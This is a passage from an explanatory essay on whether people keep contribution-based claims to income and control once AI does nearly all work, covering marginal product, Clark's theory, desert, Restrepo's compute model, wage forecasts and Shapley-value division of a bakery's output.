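# Contribution-Based Claims to AI When Human Labor Is No Longer Needed

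## What does it mean to share things out by contribution?

A contribution-based claim is a claim to part of what a group has produced, made because the claimant helped to produce it. Among people who work side by side, it seems fair that those who contribute more get more. But if machines come to do nearly all productive work, most people will contribute almost nothing, and by the same rule they will get almost nothing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents an economic model of such a world, in which "we would not be missed", and contrasts it with the present, when the economy would collapse if half the population stopped working.

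### Marginal product

Economists measure what a worker adds by their marginal product, which is the output that would be lost if that one person withdrew and the employer rearranged the remaining people and equipment as well as possible. Behrle, in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, a philosophical critique of pay by contribution, adds the standard condition that the employer does not hire a replacement. The market value of the lost output is the worker's marginal revenue product. The same measure applies to an oven, a field or a unit of compute (the computing resources on which AI systems run).

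Take a bakery with a fixed number of ovens and equally skilled bakers.

| Bakers | Loaves a day | Added by one more baker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 180 | 80 |
| 3 | 240 | 60 |
| 4 | 280 | 40 |
| 5 | 300 | 20 |

The additions shrink because more people share the same ovens, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. The five bakers are equally skilled, so if any one of them stayed home, the other four would bake 280 loaves. Each baker therefore has a marginal product of 20 loaves.

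Competition ties wages to this number. An owner with four bakers won't hire a fifth at a wage worth more than 20 loaves, because the fifth brings in only 20. If the five earned less than that, a rival bakery in the same position could offer them slightly more and still profit, and the bidding would push the wage up towards 20. At that wage the five together earn the value of 100 loaves. The value of the other 200 goes to whoever supplies the ovens, the building and the flour.

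Now suppose the bakery gets a robot that can do everything a baker does. A sixth worker at the ovens would add nothing, so the owner uses the robot to pack boxes, which is worth 3 loaves a day. If a baker leaves, the robot moves to the ovens and the bakery loses only the packing. Each baker's marginal product has fallen from 20 loaves a day to 3, though all five work as hard as before and bake as much bread.

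### Clark's theory of wages

The best-known attempt to draw a moral from marginal product is *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), in which the American economist John Bates Clark argued that a "natural law" governs the division of income. He claimed that competition without friction would give every agent of production the amount of wealth it creates, with wages going to labor, interest to capital, and profit to the entrepreneur who coordinates the two.

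It is hard to say what each agent creates. Clark imagines a man who fishes from a dugout canoe with a simple line and hook. The man cannot divide the catch into fish due to his effort and fish due to his equipment, since every fish is a joint product. In Clark's view, a market with employers solves this problem. Employers compare output with and without one more unit of labor, and the difference is labor's own product. He extends this result from the single worker to the whole workforce, whose pay would also equal its product if competition worked perfectly.

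The bakery example gives reason to doubt that extension. Clark's accounting credits the five bakers with 100 loaves and the equipment with 200. Yet if all five bakers left at once and there were no robot, the bakery would lose all 300. The sum of what individuals add one at a time can be far less than what they add together, and the choice between these two measures matters a good deal for formal rules of division.

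The theory mattered to Clark because socialists charged that employers robbed workers of part of what they made. He accepted that if the charge were true, "every right-minded man should become a socialist". He proposed two tests for a society. The first, its honesty, is whether each person gets what he produces. The second, its beneficence, is whether the amount each person produces, and so receives, is growing or shrinking over time. An automated economy could pass the first test and fail the second. If wages fall because labor produces less, they are still honest by Clark's standard. He even thought that workers who "create a small amount of wealth and get the whole of it" might have no wish to overturn society, but nobody has tested this on a population whose product is close to zero.

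Clark is known for holding that it is just to pay people according to what they produce, but his actual view is less clear. He asked whether such a rule is just "in the highest sense" and set the question aside as a matter of pure ethics. Fiorito and Vatiero, in *On John Bates Clark's “Naive Productivity Ethics.” A Note*, a history of the book's reception, agree that he never says outright that the rule is just, but they find many passages that can fairly be read that way. His talk of honesty, rewards and rightful ownership is hard to read any other way.

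Most of his fellow economists refused to follow him there, including several who admired his economics. One of the sharper objections that Fiorito and Vatiero collect comes from a 1908 textbook by Allyn Young. If a law raises wages, employers lay people off until the remaining workers' marginal product matches the new wage, so pay equals product again. In the bakery (again without the robot), if the legal wage were 40 loaves, the fifth baker would lose their job and the marginal product of the other four would rise from 20 to 40. Pay matches product at both wages, so the match is not evidence that either wage is fair.

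### Effort, difference and ownership

The word "contribution" covers at least three things, and disputes about it often turn on a slide from one to another.

Contribution can mean effort. In *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx described an early communist society in which workers receive certificates for the labor they supply, measured by its duration or intensity. They exchange these for goods that took the same amount of labor to produce. Stronger workers still receive more because they can work longer or harder, which Marx considered a defect. But the certificate does not depend on how much output would be lost without the worker.

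Contribution can also mean the difference someone makes to output, which marginal product measures. That difference can easily change while effort stays the same, as it did for the bakers, who worked the same hours before and after the robot arrived.

Contributing can also mean owning something that makes a difference to output. Clark argued that because capital creates a share of output, the capitalist should receive that share, and his contemporaries attacked this step most often. In 1901 his former student Thomas Nixon Carver replied that a follower of Henry George, who wanted the public to collect the rent of land, could accept everything Clark said about land's product and still deny that the landlord had any part in producing it. Carver observed that the land would still be there without landlords. He was more sympathetic to the owners of capital, because capital would not exist unless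 someone had saved and invested. In the bakery, removing the ovens reduces output by 300 loaves a day, but removing an owner who does no work there, while leaving the ovens in place, doesn't reduce it at all. Clark's son, the economist John Maurice Clark, later conceded most of the point, accepting that income would measure what people deserve only under ideal competition and with a perfectly just distribution of property, education and opportunity.

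In an ordinary economy the three senses overlap enough for people to treat them as one, since someone who works hard usually makes some difference and often owns some tools or savings. Automation reduces that overlap. People can work as hard as before while making less difference, and in Restrepo's model most income eventually goes to the owners of computing resources. The puzzle arises from the difference-making sense, so from here on "contribution" on its own means the difference a person makes to output.

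### Desert and the contribution principle

Marginal product is a quantity of bread or money. Turning it into a moral claim requires the idea of desert, which is what others owe a person because of something about that person, such as effort or achievement. A full statement of desert names who deserves, what they deserve and on what basis. Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on the rules in force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and caring one. The rich grandchild is entitled to the money but does not deserve it. The entry also describes a widely accepted constraint, the aboutness principle, under which a person can deserve something only on the basis of a fact about that person. This makes it harder to base desert on marginal product, which depends heavily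 on what other people do.

The contribution principle is the view that people should be rewarded in proportion to their productive contribution. Behrle, who rejects using the principle to justify large inequalities, gives what may be the best case for it. An economy exists, roughly, to benefit the people in it, so a worker's contribution is the benefit their work brings to others. Marginal revenue product roughly measures that benefit. The measure is poor in places because prices depend on what customers can afford, so a baker with rich customers scores higher than an equally useful baker with poor ones.

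Defenders such as the philosopher Thomas Mulligan also appeal to psychological research in which people across many settings think that what someone gets out of a joint enterprise should match what they put in. Behrle accepts the finding for the sake of argument but notes that the experiments almost never include cases where people produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about complex economies, where such cases are everywhere.

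The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists two bases for desert besides contribution: effort, and compensation for the costs that people bear in their work. Appealing to effort may not help people whose work machines have overtaken, because the entry adds that on all these views only activity directed at raising the social product counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise observes that quixotic effort is rarely a basis for desert. Someone who kneads dough by hand beside an idle machine that could do it better has worked hard, but it is doubtful that others owe them a wage for it.

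Two other rules of division do not tie a person's share to what they produce, so no one receives less under them just because a machine can do their work. Under equal shares, everyone receives the same level of material goods because people are moral equals. Under shares by need, each person's share depends on what they need, as in the slogan Marx reserved for a later stage of communism, "to each according to his needs".

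The contrast is less stark in practice because few people hold only the contribution principle. Desert theories usually cover only working adults and leave basic needs to other principles. Marx's scheme also sets aside funds for schools, health services and those unable to work before workers receive their certificates. A society could pay workers by contribution and still keep everyone fed. Whether a share near zero refutes the principle, as the zero-share argument claims, depends on what the principle was meant to cover.

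Desert is also different from incentive, though people often confuse the two. Incentive pay is meant to bring about future work, while deserved pay is for work already done. The incentive argument for paying people by what they contribute weakens once nobody needs to motivate them to work, but the desert argument, if it was ever sound, is unaffected.

### Income, control and power

A claim to AI's output may be a claim to income, meaning a share of what the systems earn, or to control, meaning the power to decide what they do. The two can belong to different people. A shareholder without voting rights receives dividends but makes no decisions, while a central bank governor on a fixed salary has a great deal of power but takes no share of the proceeds. The grounds for the two claims can also differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates economic goods, such as money and jobs, from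 political ones, such as rights and opportunities, and includes simply being a citizen among the possible bases for deserving things from a government. Someone who adds nothing to output may therefore have a weak claim to income based on contribution but a strong claim to a say on other grounds.

A just claim is also distinct from the power to enforce it. An infant is owed care but cannot compel anyone to provide it. The reverse is also possible, since a thief who holds the only key to the ovens can extract a good deal that he isn't owed. Workers have had both the claim and the power more often than not, and Clark's theory helps explain why. Clark held that bargaining changes wages only locally and within narrow limits, because labor's productive power caps what workers can get from employers, however shrewd or firm they are. In his account, marginal product is both the measure of what workers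 are owed and roughly what an employer would lose if one of them quit.

The second quantity is a source of bargaining leverage, the ability to win better terms by credibly threatening to withhold something others need. A baker who threatens to quit puts 20 loaves a day at stake before the robot arrives and 3 afterwards. The bakers lose this leverage even if they still deserve their old wage, and proving that they deserve it would not give them the power to obtain it. Although owners in his day still needed workers, Marx saw the same vulnerability in anyone who owns nothing except the capacity to work, because such a person can work, and therefore live, only with the permission of those who own the means of production.

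### Full automation

Full automation means that AI and robots can do all economically valuable work without human input, whether or not people still do some of it. Restrepo likewise distinguishes feasible from realized automation, arguing that artificial general intelligence makes it possible to do any work with enough compute, but that leaving some tasks to people may be cheaper when the compute has better uses. People could therefore still have jobs and earn wages under full automation, but they could no longer claim that the work would stop without them.

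Restrepo counts physical work as part of this, assuming that computer systems can operate the necessary machinery, and also counts social tasks such as therapy. A therapist's human touch may be hard to match, but Restrepo supposes that a sufficiently capable and attentive system would make up for its absence. This is the most contestable part of the premise. If some customers want a human being, and not just the results a human gets, no amount of compute can provide that.

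Full automation is a limiting case. In 2026, firms and households still depend on human work, and a mass walkout would be a catastrophe. The limiting case is useful because it separates the difference people make from the effort and ownership that usually accompany it. But workers can end up in the bakers' position without full automation. One robot was enough to cut the marginal product of all five bakers, which stopped falling at 3 loaves only because the robot had something else worth doing.

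## How far would full automation reduce what people contribute?

The bakers' marginal product stayed at 3 loaves a day only because the robot also had a packing job. Restrepo models a whole economy on the same idea. In the model, compute always has another use, so a person who does some work frees compute for that use and is therefore worth paying. What people add never falls to zero, but it stops growing while output keeps growing, so in the long run almost none of the output comes from human work.

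### Work, compute and bottlenecks

The model divides production into kinds of work, such as baking, bookkeeping and nursing. Each kind has its own α, the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If people supply L units of one kind and firms assign q units of compute to it, the economy gets L + q/α units of that work. As long as nobody knows how to automate a kind of work, its α is infinite and compute adds nothing to it.

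Restrepo assumes that every α eventually becomes finite, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that total compute grows without limit. He also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Compute is still finite at any given moment, so using it for one job leaves less for others.

What happens to each kind of work depends on whether growth requires it. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only when the amount of that work or the value of each unit also keeps growing. His examples include producing energy, sheltering people and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and without its price rising without limit. Hospitality and crafts may be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics may be too. These are only illustrations, because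 the boundary between the two categories depends on what people in the future want.

Firms eventually use compute for every bottleneck. Suppose only people produced energy and computers did everything else. The computers would produce more every year, but the size of the workforce would limit the supply of energy, so each additional unit of energy would become more valuable. Eventually it would be worth using compute to produce energy, however much compute that took. People could still work in energy, but growth would no longer depend on them.

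This seems to conflict with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which many people take to mean that humans and AI should each specialize in what they do relatively well, as two trading countries would. Restrepo replies that the principle requires only one country to specialize. When a very large country trades with a tiny one, the large country makes both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the tiny country trades.

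### Why output becomes a sum

Once compute does some of the work in every bottleneck, a person's work is worth the compute it frees. If an hour of baking takes 10 units of compute to replace and an hour of bookkeeping takes 4, someone who can do both should bake, because that frees 10 units for other uses. Restrepo calls the higher figure the compute-equivalent units, or CEU, of that person's skill.

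The rest is algebra. The amount of work done, L + q/α, is the same as (αL + q)/α, so people who do L units of work count as an extra αL units of compute. Adding these up across all kinds of work gives a single pool of resources, and constant returns make output proportional to the size of the pool. If all work is a bottleneck and people choose the work that frees the most compute, output is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s))

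where Q is total compute, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, Σ means adding up over all skills, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. If people alone do some supplementary work, the formula gains another term for it, which does not grow with Q.

Suppose ten people have a CEU of 10 each and a unit of compute yields $2 of output. With 900 units of compute, output is $2 × (900 + 100), or $2,000, of which people earn $200, or $20 each. If compute grows to 99,900 units, output rises to $200,000. Each person still earns $20, but the labor share falls from 10% to 0.1%.

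In many models of today's economy, output depends on labor multiplied by equipment, so it would be zero without people. As a group, people therefore add far more than the sum of their individual marginal products, as the bakers did before the robot came. That gap disappears when output is the sum of what people and machines produce separately. If all ten people in the example left, output would fall by $200, which equals their combined wages.

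The same reasoning explains why wages stay positive and why they have a ceiling. Hiring someone frees compute that can produce A × CEU elsewhere, so competition among employers pushes the wage up to that amount. The wage can't go higher, because using compute would then be cheaper. People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than this, because firms would automate the work if they earned more. Restrepo argues that so many people already do these jobs that replacing them isn't worth the compute. The jobs may therefore last, but their pay won't keep rising indefinitely.

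### How small the labor share could become

In this model, the labor share cannot exceed the human part of the total pool, which is Σ CEU(s)H(s) divided by Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the top figure, 8 billion people would perform 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. He puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run. The middle row of the table uses an illustrative value between those two capacities.

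| Total compute (operations a second) | Human part of the pool | Upper bound on the labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 8 × 10²⁷ / (10²¹ + 8 × 10²⁷) | 99.99999% |
| 10³⁰ | 8 × 10²⁷ / (10³⁰ + 8 × 10²⁷) | 0.8% |
| 10⁵⁴ | 8 × 10²⁷ / (10⁵⁴ + 8 × 10²⁷) | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ % |

The bound in the first row has no effect because there is so little compute today compared with the combined capacity of human brains, so it is not a prediction that workers will receive nearly everything. The calculation also assumes that replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, and nobody knows whether that is right. With 10¹⁶ operations per person, the bound in the middle row would be 0.008%.

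The bound also limits how much output would fall if everyone stopped working. With compute at 10³⁰, the loss would be less than 1%. This is why Restrepo says "we would not be missed". He adds that work used to give people recognition as well as income, because they could see that their efforts improved other people's lives. In his model, people would still be paid for what they add, but living standards would hardly depend on their work.

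### Would wages fall too?

Wages need not vanish when labor's share of income does, as in the example of the ten people earning $20 each. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. He imagines a "no-AGI zone" in which a small cross-section of the workforce, say 1%, produces things in the old way. If wages in the old economy came to $100 billion, constant returns imply that the zone would produce $1 billion. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. Suppose total wages had fallen to $60 billion. Moving 1% of workers into the zone would then cost $0.6 billion and gain $1 billion, so someone could profit by doing it. In a competitive economy no such opportunity would remain, so total wages can't be below $100 billion.

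The proof works only if the zone needs nothing but people. A real zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the data centers for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails in that case. He is left with a weaker result, that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources cannot fall. He finds this reassuring because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own no land, so tenants could lose while landlords gained. Restrepo also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the harm.

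The result also depends on the starting point, because the proof compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain if it became fully automated.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models automation as advancing from simple tasks to complex ones. At any point, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Automation raises wages at first, because machines make their own tasks plentiful and labor becomes relatively scarce. But as fewer tasks remain that only people can do, there are eventually more than enough workers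 to do them. Some workers then take on tasks that machines can also do, and from that point an additional worker adds no more to output than an additional unit of capital.

When this happens depends on how much capital there is relative to labor. If the two are equal, measured so that a unit of either does the same work, it happens once machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labor, it happens at about 91%. In one example of the second case, wages climb steeply until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

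Wages in the example rise to nearly seven times their level when machines could do nothing, then fall back to that level. Output after the fall is A(K + L), the same kind of sum as Restrepo's, with capital K in place of compute. The two results are compatible because workers in the example lose most of their peak pay but still earn as much as they would without machines, as Restrepo's proof requires.

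Investment can postpone a fall in wages by making capital more plentiful, but cannot prevent it if the complexity of human tasks has a limit. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5, and wages collapse in both cases even though output grows far faster than usual. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse there too, but recover once enough capital has built up to make labor scarce again. If the tail is thick enough, wages can rise forever.

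In Restrepo's account of the transition, workers with particular skills can suffer similar losses. A group of workers may earn a premium for the only one of their tasks that AI can't yet do, but they lose it when AI learns that task. Their wages drop suddenly if the obstacle was know-how. If it was compute, firms automate the task gradually and wages adjust smoothly.

### Why theory does not settle the direction of wages

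The economist Philip Trammell objects to how Korinek and Suh calculate the wage after full automation. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labor, and A and B are their respective productivities. The wage is then B, however many machines there are, and basic theory does not determine how large B is. According to Trammell, Korinek and Suh reach a low value by making capital and labor more substitutable while holding another parameter of the production function fixed. Holding a different parameter fixed could have given almost any value. Trammell says he confirmed with Korinek that there was no particular justification for their choice.

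Trammell thinks almost any model implies that full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers the labor share. The total wage bill is output multiplied by the labor share, so it could rise or fall. The table shows results from three of his production functions for one unit of labor, with A and B set to 1 and capital growing from 100 to 10,000 units.

| Output | Relation between people and machines | Wage | Labor share |
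|---|---|---|---|
| (√K + √L)² | Machines can replace people but also make them a little more productive | Rises from 11 to 101 | Falls from 9% to 1% |
| K + L | Machines replace people exactly | Stays at 1 | Falls from 1% to 0.01% |
| √(K + L) | Machines replace people exactly, and something else, such as land, is in fixed supply | Falls from 0.05 to 0.005 | Falls from 0.5% to 0.005% |

The third row is closest to the common intuition that no one will hire a person at a decent wage when a robot can do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell thinks this intuition is sound for a single occupation, where an influx of robots lowers the price of what the occupation produces. It does not automatically hold for the whole economy, because if a kilowatt-hour can do a day's work everywhere, kilowatt-hours become valuable and their price rises to match. Robots crowd people out only if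 there is too little of something that both need.

Wages could also fall without such a shortage. If AI makes capital very productive on its own, owners may move it out of tools that help people and into production that needs no people. Workers would have less equipment and produce less. Whether they end up worse off depends on how fast technology that assists workers improves compared with technology that needs no workers.

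The research group Epoch AI has published a pessimistic case based on shortages. On this account, AGIs could in the short run multiply as fast as computer hardware while railroads and factories grew slowly, leaving a huge workforce with too little to work with. New technology might make up for this, perhaps for many years, but innovation can't continue at a constant rate forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slowed, scarce land and energy would hold wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution.

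In that earlier economy, wages had a floor. If they fell below what people needed to survive, people died, and the shortage of workers pushed wages up again. AGIs would remove this floor because they could keep working for the cost of their electricity, and their owners might outbid people for the land used to grow food. Comparative advantage implies that people gain by trading with AGIs, but their earnings could still be too low to buy enough food.

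Trammell guesses, without using a model, that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These estimates cover only wages, and people might still live comfortably on dividends or government payments. Trammell considers natural resources a weak drag on wages because they account for a small share of spending today. That small share is a good reason to doubt that wages will collapse soon, but it is much weaker evidence about an economy thousands of times larger.

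### Would people still want human work?

All these models assume that machines can do any work people do. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this is possible in sport, where much of the value comes from watching people struggle and succeed. They do not think such exceptions would stop an economy from growing without human labor, because AI needs to do only enough kinds of work to keep output rising. But the exceptions could greatly affect the share of output that goes to people.

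Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this person has only a mild taste for human work. Even so, the labor share can become very large, because prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would bring, and one more machine-made good brings almost none once people have plenty. If L stays at 1, people spend 12% of their income on human services when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Everyone who works would then be a performer of some kind.

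As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. Standard models tend to miss this because they treat everything the economy produces as a single good. They usually also assume that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they become. Thompson and colleagues make a similar criticism of Restrepo's model, which combines technology and consumer tastes in one formula.

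Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to approach zero. People would also compete for scarce things other than human services, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts and goods under patent. Some things that machines produce, such as weapons and legal services, would keep their value because people want more of them than their rivals have. Human services also take time to enjoy. Someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up other ways of spending it, and those alternatives get better as machine-made entertainment improves. People might then turn down a human service even if it were free, just as few would go back to riding slow, bumpy horses at no charge.

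Trammell's main argument concerns new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on songs. That didn't happen, because inventors kept coming up with things that no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth, as other companies developed alternatives. Trammell also cites Hubmer's research showing that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. The labor share fell anyway, because people found so many new uses for capital.

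The soda comparison is less convincing than the rest. Other sodas could replace Coke because they satisfied the same desire, but someone who wants to be with another human being may not accept any machine as a substitute. Trammell concedes that this could be true of much entertainment, and notes that people spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers play it. Law and custom could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

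A high labor share might still benefit most people little, because a few stars could collect most of it. Wages for everyone else would then shrink as a share of output, much as they do in Restrepo's model. Human performance is also a small part of the economy at present, with wages in the whole US arts, entertainment and recreation sector coming to less than 0.6% of GDP.

The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, doubts that most work will become superfluous. She imagines a shoe factory where 100 workers make 2,000 pairs a day until a new robot halves the time each shoe takes. The owner could cut everyone's hours in half at full pay, dismiss half the workers, or keep all of them at full hours and make 4,000 pairs. Making more is the most profitable choice as long as the extra shoes sell. Nieswandt concludes that in a competitive market automation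 leads to more products, with little effect on the number of jobs. The US record so far supports her conclusion, since workers have become about five times as productive since 1947, yet most employees still report working 40 hours a week or more.

However, the robots in her example leave the finishing touches to people, so the owner needs workers to make more shoes. Under full automation, the owner could buy more robots instead. Nieswandt regarded such AI as speculative and described a consensus among researchers that AI would remain limited to narrow, repetitive tasks. General-purpose models have since proved that view wrong. Her argument still explains well why partial automation has not caused lasting mass unemployment. It is also compatible with Restrepo's conclusion, because everyone could have a job even if all workers together added less than 1% of output.

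### Labor's share and the forecasts in 2026

The US labor share is far from zero, but it is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Workers in nonfarm businesses received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% that quarter with no increase in hours worked. The figures exclude government, nonprofit institutions and households, and they rest partly on the assumption that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

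Most of the decline in workers' share of income seems to have causes other than AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, that the productivity gains behind the record low in the second quarter largely predate the AI boom. Daco attributes those gains to older forms of automation, cautious hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. He also sees no reason why the share should stop falling at 50%. This is one economist's reading, not a study that separates the causes.

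The decline began long before the current generation of AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports a fall from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, although these figures may not be comparable with the quarterly ones. Economists have blamed technology, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. AI may now be adding to the decline, but we can't tell how much from the overall share.

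A falling labor share has not always been bad for wages. Autor and Kausik estimate that it accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced the share also made output much larger. Their calculation assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because dominant companies used their market power to keep more of the income, workers lost money without the offsetting growth in output.

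Forecasts of full automation differ by most of a century. Korinek and Suh based their scenarios on a May 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. The Forethought essay cites a survey by Grace and colleagues, published in 2025, in which AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labor was soon after 2100. Epoch AI's guess about wages implies at least a 1 in 3 chance of AGI by 2045, since AGI would cause the wage collapse. The forecasts differ partly because they cover different events, and people may expect AI to match human abilities long before machines take over every occupation. All three forecasts predate the rapid advances of 2026.

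Firms may take a long time to automate work even after it becomes possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A faster fall in costs would shorten the wait. Thompson and colleagues also warn that growth in compute could slow because chipmakers are approaching the limits of how small they can make components.

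Restrepo's bound gives a rough idea of how much compute must grow for his conclusion to hold. If replacing one person takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, the world's compute would have to grow 8-million-fold from 10²¹ operations a second, or about 23 doublings, just to equal the human total. If it takes 10¹⁵, the lowest figure he uses, compute would have to grow 8,000-fold, or about 13 doublings. With a doubling every two years, the bound would take about 46 years to fall to 50% in the first case and 26 in the second, and 50% is only slightly below the present US labor share.

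## What do the standard formulas for dividing joint gains give replaceable workers?

In the bakery without the robot, competition gives the five bakers 100 of the 300 loaves, but a rule that rewards contribution might divide the loaves differently. Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can gain by acting together, has two standard ways to divide such a total. The Shapley value gives each participant the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the group could form. The core is the set of divisions under which no subgroup could get more for its members by leaving.

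### Coalitional games

A coalitional game consists of a list of players and a number v(S) for every possible group S of them. Each group is called a coalition, and v(S) is what it can produce. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines v(S) as the amount that the coalition's members can be sure of getting whatever the other players do, and assumes that the members can pass money freely among themselves.

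The bakery becomes a game with six players, the owner and the five bakers. A coalition without the owner has no ovens and makes nothing. The owner, who doesn't bake, makes nothing alone, 100 loaves with one baker, 180 with two, and so on up to 300 with all five. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used the same structure to model a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. *Ownership and the Production Function* (Shapley and Shubik, 1967) also analyzes other arrangements, including feudalism, a village commune and corporate ownership.

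The calculation is based on existing ownership and counts the ovens as the owner's contribution, so Carver's complaint that land would still be there without landlords doesn't affect the result. Anyone who shares his doubt has to raise it earlier, when deciding what each party contributes.

### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953. If the six people enter the bakery one at a time, each can be credited with whatever their arrival adds. A person's Shapley value is their average credit across all possible orders of arrival.

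The owner is equally likely to find zero, one, two, three, four or five bakers already inside. The owner's arrival therefore adds 0, 100, 180, 240, 280 or 300 loaves, and the average is 183.3. The five bakers are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 116.7 loaves equally and get 23.3 each. In general, with n players in total and s players in coalition S, player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

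where the sum runs over every coalition S that includes i. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S and before everyone else.

This rule gives a baker more than the competitive wage of 20 loaves, because in some orders the baker arrives when the crew is small and an extra worker adds many loaves. Shapley notes that the value can also fall below the competitive wage, depending on how output rises with the number of workers.

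Averaging over imaginary arrivals may look arbitrary, but Shapley derived the rule from a few general conditions. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the whole group produces.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Additivity: if the same people take part in two separate ventures, each person's share of the combined venture is the sum of their shares in the two.
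- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. He listed three because his efficiency condition included the null-player condition, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* shows.

Additivity is mostly a mathematical convenience, and in 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value can be derived without it. He kept efficiency, which requires a rule to divide the whole gain, and symmetry, which requires it to give equal contributors equal shares. He replaced the other two axioms with marginality, which requires a player's share to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies all three.

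The moral argument depends mostly on the null-player axiom, which gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing. The LessWrong post *worked examples of shapley values* motivates the rule with a restaurant where three servers work all night while a fourth spends two hours on a smoke break. Most people would say the four don't deserve equal pay, but the fourth server also chose not to work, so the example appeals to effort as well as contribution. It's less obvious that someone should get nothing because a machine can now do their job.

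### The core

A division is in the core if every coalition receives at least as much as it could produce by itself. Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies introduced it to game theory in 1959. Serrano presents the core as a prediction of what people will agree to when any group is free to leave, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what is fair.

In any game, a core division gives no player more than the whole group would lose without them. The owner and four of the bakers can make 280 loaves on their own, so a core division must give those five at least 280 between them. That leaves at most 20 for the fifth baker, which is exactly a baker's marginal product. The core doesn't guarantee players that much. Each baker could receive anything from 0 to 20 loaves, because the bakers have no better alternative without ovens.

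The Shapley division of the bakery exceeds this ceiling. It gives the owner and four of the bakers 276.7 loaves in total, but they could make 280 without the fifth. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that no subgroup can gain by leaving a Shapley division as long as groups make at least as much together as apart. The bakery is a counterexample, since it meets that condition.

The Shapley value always lies in the core when a game is convex, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows, according to *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025). The bakery game is not convex because each extra baker adds less than the one before.

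Some games have an empty core. If any two of three people can seize a prize, for example, every proposed split leaves some pair able to do better by taking the prize themselves. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign that any agreement would be fragile.

### Ten workers who are all needed

Suppose one person owns a machine with room for ten workers. Each worker adds 10 units of output if the owner takes part and nothing otherwise, so the whole group makes 100.

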